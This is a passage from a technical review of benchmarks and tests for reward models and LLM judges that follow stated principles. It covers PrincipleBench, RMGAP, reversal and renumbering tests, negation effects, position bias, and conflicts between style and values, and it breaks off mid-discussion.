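| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 84.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 79.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
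| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 89.7 | 100 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 84.4 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 78.1 | 56.3 |
| Language compliance | 24 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 41.7 |
| All | 487 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 67.2 |

The Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5% without being given any principle. The best principle-following model scored only 2.1 points higher, or ten items out of 487, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

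The stated principle probably helped somewhat on repetition, where the scalar RLBFF model got all 39 items right and the Bradley–Terry model missed four. Repetition is a minor fault that a judge of overall quality might overlook. But half the benchmark's items concern factual accuracy or prompt requirements, which any good reward model rewards even without a stated principle.

The same two scalar models differ far more on RM-Bench's hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The Bradley–Terry model got 64.2% of those comparisons right. The RLBFF model, given principles such as "accuracy of facts", got 80.5%. On the easy split, where style favours the right answer, the RLBFF model was slightly worse, at 85.5% against 89.2%. It evidently relies less on style, and some of that comes from the way it was trained as well as from the principle in the test. RewardAnything, given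 a principle that puts accuracy above presentation, got 81.5% on the hard split. (Yu and colleagues report 84.4%, but the group that runs RM-Bench's leaderboard found that they had used an inaccurate formula, and Wang and colleagues give the corrected figure.)

A stated principle can therefore make a large difference when other features of the responses favor the wrong one. Wang and colleagues did nothing to create such conflicts in PrincipleBench, and it probably has few of them, so it is a poor test of whether a model uses the principle.

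### Why the generative models did badly on PrincipleBench

RewardAnything and R3 are both meant to follow principles, but both scored far below the Bradley–Terry model. The requirement to get each item right in both orders explains only part of this gap. RewardAnything met it on 73.5% of the items. On the other 26.5%, it was right in one order at most, so its average over single orders could be at most 73.5 + 13.25 = 86.75%, which is still below the Bradley–Terry model's 89.5%. The requirement also doesn't apply to the generative RLBFF model, which scores responses one at a time and still did 7.8 points worse than the scalar version.

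Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation. Developers usually build generative reward models on reasoning models, whose training rewards correct answers in mathematics and code. These models may therefore give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities like clarity and repetition. The results for the generative RLBFF model fit this explanation fairly well. It scored 5 points lower than the scalar version on factual accuracy, but 15 points lower on alignment with the prompt and 18 points lower on repetition.

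RewardAnything's results do not fit this pattern. It scored lowest on factual accuracy, at 61.7%, and repetition was one of its best principles. Size may matter more here, because RewardAnything has 8 billion parameters, the scalar models have 70 billion, and larger models store more facts. A small judge can correctly interpret a principle that favors accurate answers but lack the facts to identify them.

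A model could also score higher on a benchmark whose labels come from the same source as its training data. PrincipleBench's annotations come from the same project as the training data for Wang and colleagues' models, and RABench's labels come from RewardAnything's teachers. Each team's model did well on its own team's benchmark. RewardAnything scored 81.9% on RABench and 73.5% on PrincipleBench, but these scores aren't directly comparable because random guessing gets 50% on the first and 25% on the second.

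### RMGAP and preferences inside the prompt

RMGAP avoids the main weakness of the other two benchmarks because a model that ignores the preference scores no better than chance. Its 1,097 instances cover chat, creative writing, reasoning, and safe prompts that sound dangerous. Each instance has four responses, each of which is the right answer to a different version of the prompt.

Zhou and Li built the responses from five dimensions of style: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Each dimension has five levels; conciseness, for example, runs from "terse" to "verbose". For every instance they chose four combinations of levels that were at least 8 steps apart in total, out of a possible 20. One language model, drawn from a pool of seven, normally wrote all four responses, so differences in ability between models have little effect. For mathematics and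 code, automatic checks ensured that the answers were correct.

A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. In one instance, the original question is what armed robbery is. The prompt for a formal, terse response comes from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents, while the prompt for a casual, wordy response comes from someone who has to explain the subject to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each instance has 12 prompts, all paired with the same four responses.

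Suppose a model ranks these four responses in the same order whichever preference it is given. Its top-ranked response is correct for one of the four preferences, so its best-of-4 accuracy is 25%. Across the four preferences, the correct response ranks above three, two, one and none of the others, so the model gets 6 of 12 comparisons right, or 50%. Random guessing would give the same two scores on average, so ranking by general quality alone gives no advantage on this test.

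Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four domains.

| Model | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Generative, listwise | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Generative, listwise | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
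| Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, yes or no | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, listwise | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Generative, pointwise | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Generative, pointwise | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best models pick the right response about half the time, twice as often as chance. This is lower than the scores on the other benchmarks, as expected, because general quality no longer helps models identify the right response. It is still a weak result for a system meant to recognise what a user wants.

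Every domain was hard, but some were harder than others. The Skywork model's pairwise accuracy was about 73% on chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that correct answers in mathematics and code leave less room for differences in style, so the four responses are harder to tell apart.

RMGAP is a weak test of conciseness alone, because the four responses differ in several dimensions at once and two of them may be equally concise. Its "verbose" responses average 1,117 tokens, about twice the 528 of its "terse" ones. This difference is much smaller than the one between the two Denver answers.

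### Ties and unstable rankings

The low pointwise scores are partly an artefact of how ties are counted. In this method, the generative model gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10. Zhou and Li count a comparison as correct only if the right response scores higher, so every tie is an error. They also assign a score of 5 whenever they can't extract a number after three attempts, which creates more ties.

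Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of only 30% with this method, which counts ties as errors. A model that guessed on the pairs it scored differently would have to tie on 40% of all pairs to get such a low accuracy, and a better model would have to tie on more. If Zhou and Li had split ties evenly between the two responses, Llama's accuracy would have been at least 50%. The scalar models hardly ever tie because their scores have many decimal places.

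Consistency also puts some models at a disadvantage because it requires all four responses to stay in the same order, while the prompt only identifies the best one. For the teenagers' workshop, it hardly matters whether the legal definition comes third or fourth. A model that always ranked the right response first and put the other three in random order would have perfect best-of-4 accuracy, but its consistency would be 1/6 × 1/6, or 2.8%.

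Zhou and Li say listwise ranking is unstable because choosing among 24 possible orders is difficult, which makes the ranking sensitive to small changes in the prompt. But they also shuffle the responses before showing them to the model. If they reshuffle for each paraphrase, some of the inconsistency comes from the order of the responses, not the wording. Running the identical prompt three times would show how much, but they don't report doing this.

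Most of the scalar models were more consistent than most of the generative ones. Seven of the eight scalar models scored between 49% and 60%, and the eighth scored 0.6%. The generative methods ranged from 0.2%, which is what random rankings would give, to 60.4%, the highest score overall. Two models trained with direct preference optimization reached 56% and 59%, although their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%. Like the fixed ranking, these two models have stable preferences that barely respond to the user's.

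### Scalar and generative models compared

Generative models rank highest on RABench, while a small scalar model ties for first on RMGAP. The two benchmarks tested some of the same models, or closely related ones, so we can compare their results. The table gives pairwise accuracy. The last row is the score a model can reach from default preferences alone. For RABench, this is the score of RewardAnything when trained without principles.

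| Model | RABench | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| GRM (scalar; 3B on RABench, 8B on RMGAP) | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (listwise) | 71.3% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek (listwise; V3 on RABench, V3.2 on RMGAP) | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Default preferences alone | 67.4% | 50% |

Scalar models scored about the same on RMGAP as on RABench, while generative models scored 13 points lower. The score available from default preferences alone was also lower on RMGAP, by about 17 points. Relative to that baseline, generative models did slightly better on RMGAP and scalar models did much better. Scalar models scored below the baseline on RABench, so there is no evidence that they used the principles there, but they scored about 14 points above it on RMGAP, so they must have responded to the preference. The comparison is rough because default preferences differ from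 model to model.

The most likely reason is that RMGAP puts the preference in the user's prompt, and ordinary reward models learn from prompts. If a user asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers, raters mark down a response full of legal terms, and the reward model learns to do the same. In training, these models have never seen a separate principle addressed to the judge. RMGAP tests whether a model can infer what a user wants from the prompt (Q), while RABench tests whether it can apply a stated principle (P).

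The choice of models and instructions also matters. The scalar models tested on RABench date from 2024, while the best one on RMGAP is from a newer generation. Most of the generative models tested on RMGAP have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The yes-or-no method has the model judge whether a response is good in terms of relevance and factuality, which directs it away from the style differences that decide the answer. Zhou and Li did not test any model trained to follow principles, such as RewardAnything, R3 or RLBFF.

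So these results don't show that one kind of output is better for following principles. The RLBFF models allow a more direct comparison, since one team trained a scalar and a generative version on the same data. The scalar version scored higher on PrincipleBench (91.6% to 83.8%), while the generative version scored higher on RM-Bench (86.2% to 83.6%) and JudgeBench (81.4% to 76.3%). Reasoning seems to help when the judge has to work out whether an answer is correct. This comparison is still imperfect, because the scalar version has 70 billion parameters and the generative one has 32 billion.

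RMGAP's own data could show how much each kind of model depends on having the preference in the prompt. A researcher could keep the four responses, restore the original prompt, and state the preference as a separate principle, such as "prefer a terse, highly formal answer". The results could then be compared with those from RMGAP's version, which puts the preference in the prompt.

### Newer benchmarks with human judgments

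Later benchmarks rely more on people. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images, audio and video as well as text, three doctoral students wrote criteria in their own words and used them to label the responses. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the annotators disagreed, leaving 3,725 preferences. Wang and colleagues similarly kept only unanimous labels. Removing disagreements gives cleaner labels but also removes the hard cases that will arise when a reward model is used.

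*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs a response that satisfies a particular user's rubric with one that violates it. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tests judges of text and images with 1,425 human judgments on 425 prompts, each judgment made under a single criterion. On 315 of the prompts, two criteria favour different responses. One *Multi-Crit* measure counts an item as correct only if the judge is right under every criterion. Another covers only the conflicts between criteria, which a judge that ignores the criteria always gets wrong.

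*PRIMEAPE* (2026) keeps ties when it compares language models' judgments with people's, in seven languages and on separate criteria such as safety, truthfulness and naturalness. On safety and truthfulness, people usually found the two responses equally good. Predicting the most common label is therefore right 66.0% of the time, and only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, at 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, three of the models were right 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner.

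The instructions to the judge also affected the results. *PRIMEAPE* tried three prompts for each of 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same judge came first with all three prompts in only four combinations. Rankings on a leaderboard that uses one prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the judges.

The newest general-purpose judges in these results are 2025 models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable and would probably score higher, particularly where judging requires knowing whether an answer is true.

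## Reversing and rewording the principle

A reward model's benchmark score reflects both how well it follows the stated principle and its default preferences. A paired test separates the two by keeping the prompt and the responses fixed and changing only the principle. The model's verdict should reverse when the principle's meaning is reversed and stay the same when only its wording or format changes.

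| Change | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning reversed | "Prefer the concise answer" becomes "Prefer the comprehensive answer" | Reverses |
| Wording changed | "Prefer the concise answer" becomes "Prefer the answer that uses fewer words" | Stays |
| Score levels renumbered | "5 = very concise" becomes "1 = very concise" | Stays |
| List reordered | The judge scores clarity before brevity instead of after it | Stays |

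A reward model has to pass both kinds of test, because each is easy to pass alone. A model that ignores the principle gives the same verdict however the principle is worded, just as fixed rankings would be perfectly consistent on RMGAP. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often a judge gives the same answer to two paraphrased prompts, and by design it gives full marks to a judge that is wrong in the same way both times. A model that guesses, by contrast, reverses its verdict on half of all pairs.

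Real judges also guess to some extent, since many give different verdicts when run twice on the same input. *PReMISE* compared six sources of rubrics, and even with the most stable one, the preferred response changed in 13.9% of re-runs. A tester should therefore also re-run the original prompt to get a baseline, and count only the changes that exceed it.

### A fixed part and a part that follows the principle

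The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let the gap be the score of the long Denver answer minus the score of the short one. Suppose it has a fixed part b, which is the model's default preference for the long answer, and a part s that follows the principle. With b = 1.2 and s = 0.8:

gap under "comprehensive" = b + s = 2.0

gap under "concise" = b − s = 0.4

The long answer wins under both principles, so the model's accuracy is 50% and its flip rate is zero, the same as for a model whose scores don't depend on the principle. But changing the principle does affect this model's scores. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the long answer's chance of being preferred falls from 88% to 60%.

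The two gaps are enough to recover both parts:

b = (2.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2

s = (2.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.8

The verdict reverses correctly only when s is larger than the size of b, and the repair for a failure depends on its cause. A model with s near zero has to learn to use the principle at all, while the model in the illustration already uses it and needs a weaker default or a stronger response to the principle.

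The flip rate also depends on the test items. Suppose s is always 0.8 and b is normally distributed across pairs with a mean of zero. If the responses in each pair are about equally good, so that b has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model reverses correctly on 89% of pairs. If they differ more and the standard deviation is 1.5, the same model reverses correctly on only 41%. This effect probably contributed to the high scores that Jia and colleagues reported for reversed criteria. When annotators re-examined 50 of the study's pairs, they found both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases.

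The calculation assumes the two principles are equally strong. If b were 1.2, and "comprehensive" raised the gap by 0.4 while "concise" lowered it by 1.2, the gaps would be 1.6 and 0, and the formula would put b at 0.8. Scoring the pair without any principle offers a rough check, because that gap should be close to b.

Also, b is not always a fault. If the short answer gave the wrong temperature, part of b would be a preference for correct answers, which the kettle manufacturer would want to keep.

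A judge that answers "yes" or "no" can also have a fixed bias toward one of the two words. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used the same algebra to isolate this bias in a different task, where models decide whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They asked whether using the tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. A model biased toward "No" looks reluctant to act on the first question and eager to act on the second, so half the difference in apparent reluctance between the two questions measures the bias. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the bias accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. The other 12 were still reluctant after correcting for it.

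### Reversed health rubrics

Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two small models, one Gemma and one Llama. For each conversation, Mistral-7B wrote a reversed version of one criterion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged whether the answer satisfied the original criterion and whether it satisfied the reversed one. The table compares the two verdicts.

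| Verdicts on the two versions | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

If every reversal were exact, a perfect judge would always give different verdicts on a criterion and its reversal. Nearly all the verdicts that did not change were "violated". The low figures seem to show a judge that ignores the criterion and goes by its general opinion of the answer, but such a judge would also have said "satisfied" twice about the answers it liked.

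Some of those double violations may be correct. The criterion "explains that altitude lowers the boiling point" could be reversed to "claims that altitude raises the boiling point". The short Denver answer contains neither claim, so it violates both criteria. Only a strict complement, such as "does not explain that altitude lowers the boiling point", guarantees that exactly one version holds. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning of each pair had been reversed, but a pair can pass that check without being complementary.

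The judge's verdicts on a criterion and its reversal also differed about as often as unrelated verdicts would. For Gemma's answers, the judge returned "satisfied" 133 times with one version of the criteria and 51 times with the other. Unrelated verdicts with those totals would differ on 17.0% of the pairs, and the actual figure was 16.8%. For Llama's answers, the corresponding figures are 32.7% and 32.2%. So on average the judge treated a criterion and its reversal as if they were separate questions, both of which the answer usually failed, possibly because many reversals were not complements, because the judge misread them, or both.

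A second experiment kept the criterion and reversed the response. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of the pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. If the answers were as intended, 60% of its individual verdicts were right, not much better than guessing. Its verdict was "satisfied" about half the time in this experiment, so it had no general bias against the word.

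This makes the 16.8% and 32.2% hard to generalise. A judge that struggles to apply an ordinary criterion will also struggle with a reversed one, and all the models involved are small and old. The results justify running reversal tests on any reward model before using it, but they are a poor estimate of how current models would perform.

A cleaner test would also confirm that each reversal changes the right answer. *Using Context Is Not Enough* did this when it reversed the labels on a user's past choices. It kept a reversal only if every user whose preferences fitted the new labels would choose the other response. For written principles, people could label a sample of responses under both the original and reversed versions.

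### Renumbering the score levels

Changes of form avoid the problem of inexact reversals, because the right verdict does not change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions of the score levels but reversed their numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score s back to the standard scale by taking 6 − s. They also ran the standard version twice and defined the deficit as

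deficit = agreement between two standard runs − agreement between a standard and a reversed run

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, 35 settings in all. The deficit was above zero in 34 of them and above 2 percentage points in 30. The table shows some of the results on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. They calculated the deficits from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when renumbered | Deficit, in points |
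|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

The repeat run shows how much scores vary without renumbering. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 look equally robust when only their standard and renumbered scores are compared. But Gemma almost always gives the same scores when rerun, so most of its disagreement must come from the numbering. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for most of gpt-5.4's disagreement. The largest deficit, 33.3 points, was Gemma's on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale.

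Scores can change without changing the ranking they produce. On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the evaluated language models identically with both numberings. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120B, whose two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, and gpt-4o-mini, whose τ was only 0.29.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each response with both numberings and averaging the results. The logic resembles the split into b and s. Suppose a response deserves a 3 and the judge writes numbers one point too high, so it gives a 4 on the standard scale. On the reversed scale the right number is again 3, the judge again writes 4, and conversion turns this into a 2. The average is the correct 3. Real errors will seldom cancel exactly, but averaging brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 settings. It also raised accuracy on pairs in 17 of 21 settings, by at most 3.3 points. Some of that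 gain may come from breaking ties, since averages can fall between whole numbers. Averaging requires twice as many judgments.

A developer could use the same idea to correct for a default preference by scoring each answer under "concise" and under "comprehensive", then subtracting the second score from the first. In the earlier illustration, this cancels b, and the short answer scores higher by 2s, or 1.6. But it also cancels any preference for correct answers included in b, so it would suit only responses already known to be acceptable.

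### Reordering the options and the criteria

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changed the order in which a rubric lists its score levels, leaving each number attached to its description. Across the ten orders they used, every level appeared equally often in every position, so a judge unaffected by position should pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

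When a judge scored several qualities in one response, such as coherence and relevance, a quality's average score also depended on its place in the list. This effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a quality's best and worst positions was usually between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and reached 0.8 in one case. The order should have had no effect here because each quality received its own score, but it is part of the meaning of a principle that lists its goals by priority, as some of RewardAnything's do.

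These shifts can change which response ranks first. On prompts with four candidate responses, Xu and colleagues compared the average over the ten orders with ten runs in one standard order. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Position bias probably explains only part of this difference, because ten runs in the same order gave nearly identical whole-number scores, which often tie, while averages over different orders seldom tie. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which is nearly unbiased, changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of the prompts.

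Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Showing it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over a few random orders worked best for judges with a strong bias, and three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two thirds as much as ten did. For judges with little bias, there was often no clear improvement.

### Why a verdict stays put

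When a model keeps choosing the same response, the most natural explanation is learned preferences, which correspond to a large b. Jia and colleagues found signs of them in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. As judges, these models used the stated criteria, but they were less accurate when a criterion favoured the response that the original user had rejected. Jia and colleagues attribute this to an internal bias towards what most people prefer.

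Training on opposing criteria can largely overcome such a bias. Jia and colleagues used their reward model to rank language models, once for users who want long answers and once for users who want short ones. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with a Kendall's τ of −0.83. This is the closest published counterpart to the Denver test, but each ranking averages over hundreds of prompts, so the verdict could have failed to reverse on many individual pairs.

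Difficulty with negation fits the HealthBench results better than a default preference does. The judge rejected most answers under both versions, which a default preference explains poorly, and reversing a criterion often means adding a "not". Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, isolated this difficulty by writing 12 criteria for counselling conversations, each as a plain requirement and as an equivalent negative sentence, in Korean and in English. Six inexpensive models from 2025 and 2026 gave different verdicts on the two forms in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English.

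In one of Han and Kim's examples, the criterion was that the counsellor should end with a summary, and its negative form said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted in its explanation that the counsellor had summarised, but then applied the rule backwards and gave the verdict "violated". Han and Kim recommend stating requirements positively where possible, at least in Korean.

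Evidence from inside the models also supports this. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether an answer was correct and then whether it was incorrect. The internal representations of the same answer under different instructions differed mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. They then built a linear predictor of the answer's correctness that did not use those directions.

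When the question was negated, the models' own verdicts separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.665 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the predictor reached 0.802. The models therefore still held information about whether the answer was right, but often failed to turn it into the right verdict. The main experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model tested had 32 billion.

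Reversing a question can improve a judge's verdicts. *GRP* (2025) asks a judge which of two answers is worse and takes the other as the winner, which helped mainly on reasoning and mathematics. Neither "Which is worse?" nor "prefer the comprehensive answer" contains a negative word, though. Trouble with negation could explain a failure to follow "do not prefer long answers", but not a failure to switch between the two Denver principles.

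A judge might also base its verdict on the wording of the criterion rather than on the answer. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated. If those words push a judge towards "violated", adding them to reverse a criterion would produce the double violations in the table.

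The classifier does not prove that the judge uses this shortcut, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others and their text shows it. Someone could similarly predict which exam questions most pupils will fail without reading any of their answers. To test for the shortcut, a researcher could add and remove negative words while keeping the meaning the same, as Han and Kim did, and check whether the changed verdicts move mostly towards "violated".

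### Large reasoning models

Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, was much more consistent than the cheaper models in Han and Kim's study. On their constructed test cases, it changed its verdict between the plain and negative forms 3.5% of the time in Korean and never in English. Between two equivalent wordings of the same exception, it never changed its verdict in Korean and did so 2.2% of the time in English. The six cheaper models' rates, which Han and Kim report for both kinds of pair combined, range from 3.8% to 24.3% in Korean and from 2.8% to 10.1% in English. Han and Kim do not attribute the difference to Opus's size or its reasoning, because it differs from the other models in both. About 9.5% of its verdicts are missing, mostly because it ran out of space while reasoning. Claude models also drafted all the test materials.

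Renumbering still affected gpt-5.4, another reasoning model. Its deficit was zero on JudgeBench and at most 4.2 points on three other benchmarks, but 15.5 points on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias from the order of the score levels either. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, and on a set of short stories its bias fell sharply from low to medium effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

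Putting a principle among others can also change how a judge applies it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed whether responses violated each rule, first with the rule alone and then with the full list. Depending on the judge, the verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. In one case, an AI assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

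This changes more than the form, because one rule can legitimately affect the interpretation of another. Liao and colleagues also report that judges given all 57 rules together contradicted their separate verdicts on 40% to 80% of the test cases, up from 10% to 30% with two rules. Part of that increase arises because they count a case as a violation if the judge finds a violation of any rule separately. With 57 rules, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate on each rule would raise at least one false alarm in 44% of cases, if the errors were independent. The comparison of individual rules does not have this problem. Requiring the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced the contradictions for three of the judges and increased them for two.

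Reasoning models from 2026 are therefore still sensitive to form, although the effect is often small in the strongest ones. These studies changed only the presentation, so it is still unknown whether the models also fail to reverse a verdict when the meaning reverses. Claude Opus 5.5's results make difficulty with negation a less likely cause of failure in such models, at least in English. The results are weak evidence about learned preferences, since a model can understand "prefer the concise answer" and still give too much weight to the detail in the long one.

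## Principles that are irrelevant, conflicting or unranked

A reversal test gives the model one principle that clearly applies to the two responses. Real instructions are often longer and less tidy. The kettle manufacturer might supply a two-page style guide with one line on brevity and another on friendly explanations, but no ranking of the two. The model then has to find the lines that apply and choose between them when they conflict.

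### Finding the relevant lines

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models descriptions of simulated users. Each description contains about 200 statements of values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The answers place a user on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (physical and economic security) to self-expression. Four more lines describe the user's preferred style: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

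Each of the 288 users has one of 18 sets of values and one of 16 combinations of styles. Each user is paired with 24 conversations, and each conversation has four style variations and six kinds of pair, for a total of 165,888 comparisons. In one conversation, someone asks whether family is important, and GPT-4o wrote two responses that lean in opposite directions. Of the user's 200 or so value statements, only those about family help to choose between them.

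Ghate and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models and two scalar reward models, all now old. The best model picked the right response about 75% of the time when given the full description. Accuracy was over 99% with only the relevant lines.

The 99% accuracy is less informative than it looks because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 solved perfectly from the relevant lines. GPT-4.1 was not one of the six models tested, although the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini was, so some of the 25-point gap may come from comparing a strong model with weaker ones. The full description also makes the task harder by adding conflicts between values and style as well as irrelevant lines.

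In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% in three subject areas when it knew nothing about the user. It scored between 98% and 99% when it received both the user's profile, made up of past questions, and the criteria the user cared about for the current question. The irrelevant parts of the profile evidently did little harm when the model also had the relevant criteria. However, Gemini 3 Flash had an advantage because it had also written the responses.

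*Personalized RewardBench* reports that existing reward models were less accurate on average when given a user's raw profile than when given no profile. The paper also describes a separate model trained to turn each profile into criteria for the current question. Giving the reward models these criteria reversed the loss and often made them more accurate than they were with no profile.

Reasoning before the verdict can also help a model find the relevant part of a user's description. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on EVALUESTEER by 5 to 6 points when the description included values, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 2 to 4. In one successful case, GPT-4.1 Mini picked out the user's statement that God was not important in their life, then chose the response that left room for secular views. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ghate and colleagues ran with thinking mode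 off and a limit of 800 output tokens.

A description of the user can also change the score given to the same response. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used three reward models to score the same responses to 127 questions under seven conditions. The user labels explained 7% to 30% of the variation in scores. The label for a distressed, vulnerable user produced the highest scores from one model and the lowest from another.

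The paper counts any such change as an error, on the principle that quality does not depend on who is asking. That is too strict, since a doctor and a patient may need different answers. The test also used only one reference response per question, so it could not detect a change in ranking. Still, the direction of the change differed between models, which suggests that at least some of them were not using the label sensibly.

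### Default preferences about style and values

EVALUESTEER varies values and style separately, so Ghate and colleagues could also measure each model's preferences when it was given no information about the user. Most of the models favoured verbose, formal and hard-to-read responses. GPT-4.1 Mini also favoured confident ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, clearly preferred concise responses.

All six models leaned towards secular values, tending to choose responses that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. They also leaned moderately towards self-expression, favouring quality of life over physical and economic security. When given a description of the user, the models were 1 to 2 points more accurate for users with secular values than for other users.

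GPT-4o wrote both sides of every issue and may have argued the secular side better, in which case some of this preference would be for better writing. People checked the relative quality of the responses for the ten core survey questions, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Ghate and colleagues then tested conflicts between style and values. One response matched the user's values but was in a style the user disliked, and the other was in the preferred style but matched the values less well. The models received both kinds of preference but no instruction about which took priority. On average, they chose the response in the preferred style about two thirds of the time, a lead of 33 percentage points. The largest lead was 47 points, for one of the scalar models.

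The descriptions contained about 50 times as many lines about values as about style, so the models may have failed to find the relevant value. To check, Ghate and colleagues cut the description to four lines of each kind, with at least one relevant value among them. The models still favored style over values. The test was not quite even, though, because every style line applies to every response, while three of the four value lines might not apply at all.

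Many people would probably mind an answer that contradicts their beliefs more than one that is too cold or too wordy. Ghate and colleagues did not ask people about this, and the descriptions did not indicate which preference mattered more. The result therefore shows which preference these models prioritized, but not that their users would have prioritized a different one.

### Putting goals in order

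A user can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the goals. Yu and colleagues tested how much this helps on RM-Bench's hard split, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. They gave RewardAnything eight principles. Five vary the priority of length and correctness, and three vary in clarity. The table shows which response each principle favours, given a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

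| What varies | Principle, in brief | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Only length counts | Long and wrong |
| Priority | Length first, then correctness if the lengths are similar | Long and wrong |
| Priority | Length and correctness count equally, and short responses are the worst | Unclear, perhaps long and wrong |
| Priority | Correctness first, then length if both are equally correct | Short and correct |
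| Priority | Only correctness counts | Short and correct |
| Clarity | Good responses are preferred | Depends on the model's idea of "good" |
| Clarity | Good responses are accurate and detailed | Unclear |
| Clarity | Correctness first, then detail, then formatting, with a short correct answer always above a long wrong one | Short and correct |

RewardAnything scored 82.5% under the principle "only correctness counts" and 81.6% under "correctness first". The two scores should be nearly equal, because only one response in each pair is correct, so length is never needed to break a tie. Both scores may be slightly too high if Yu and colleagues calculated them with the inaccurate formula they used for their main result on this split.

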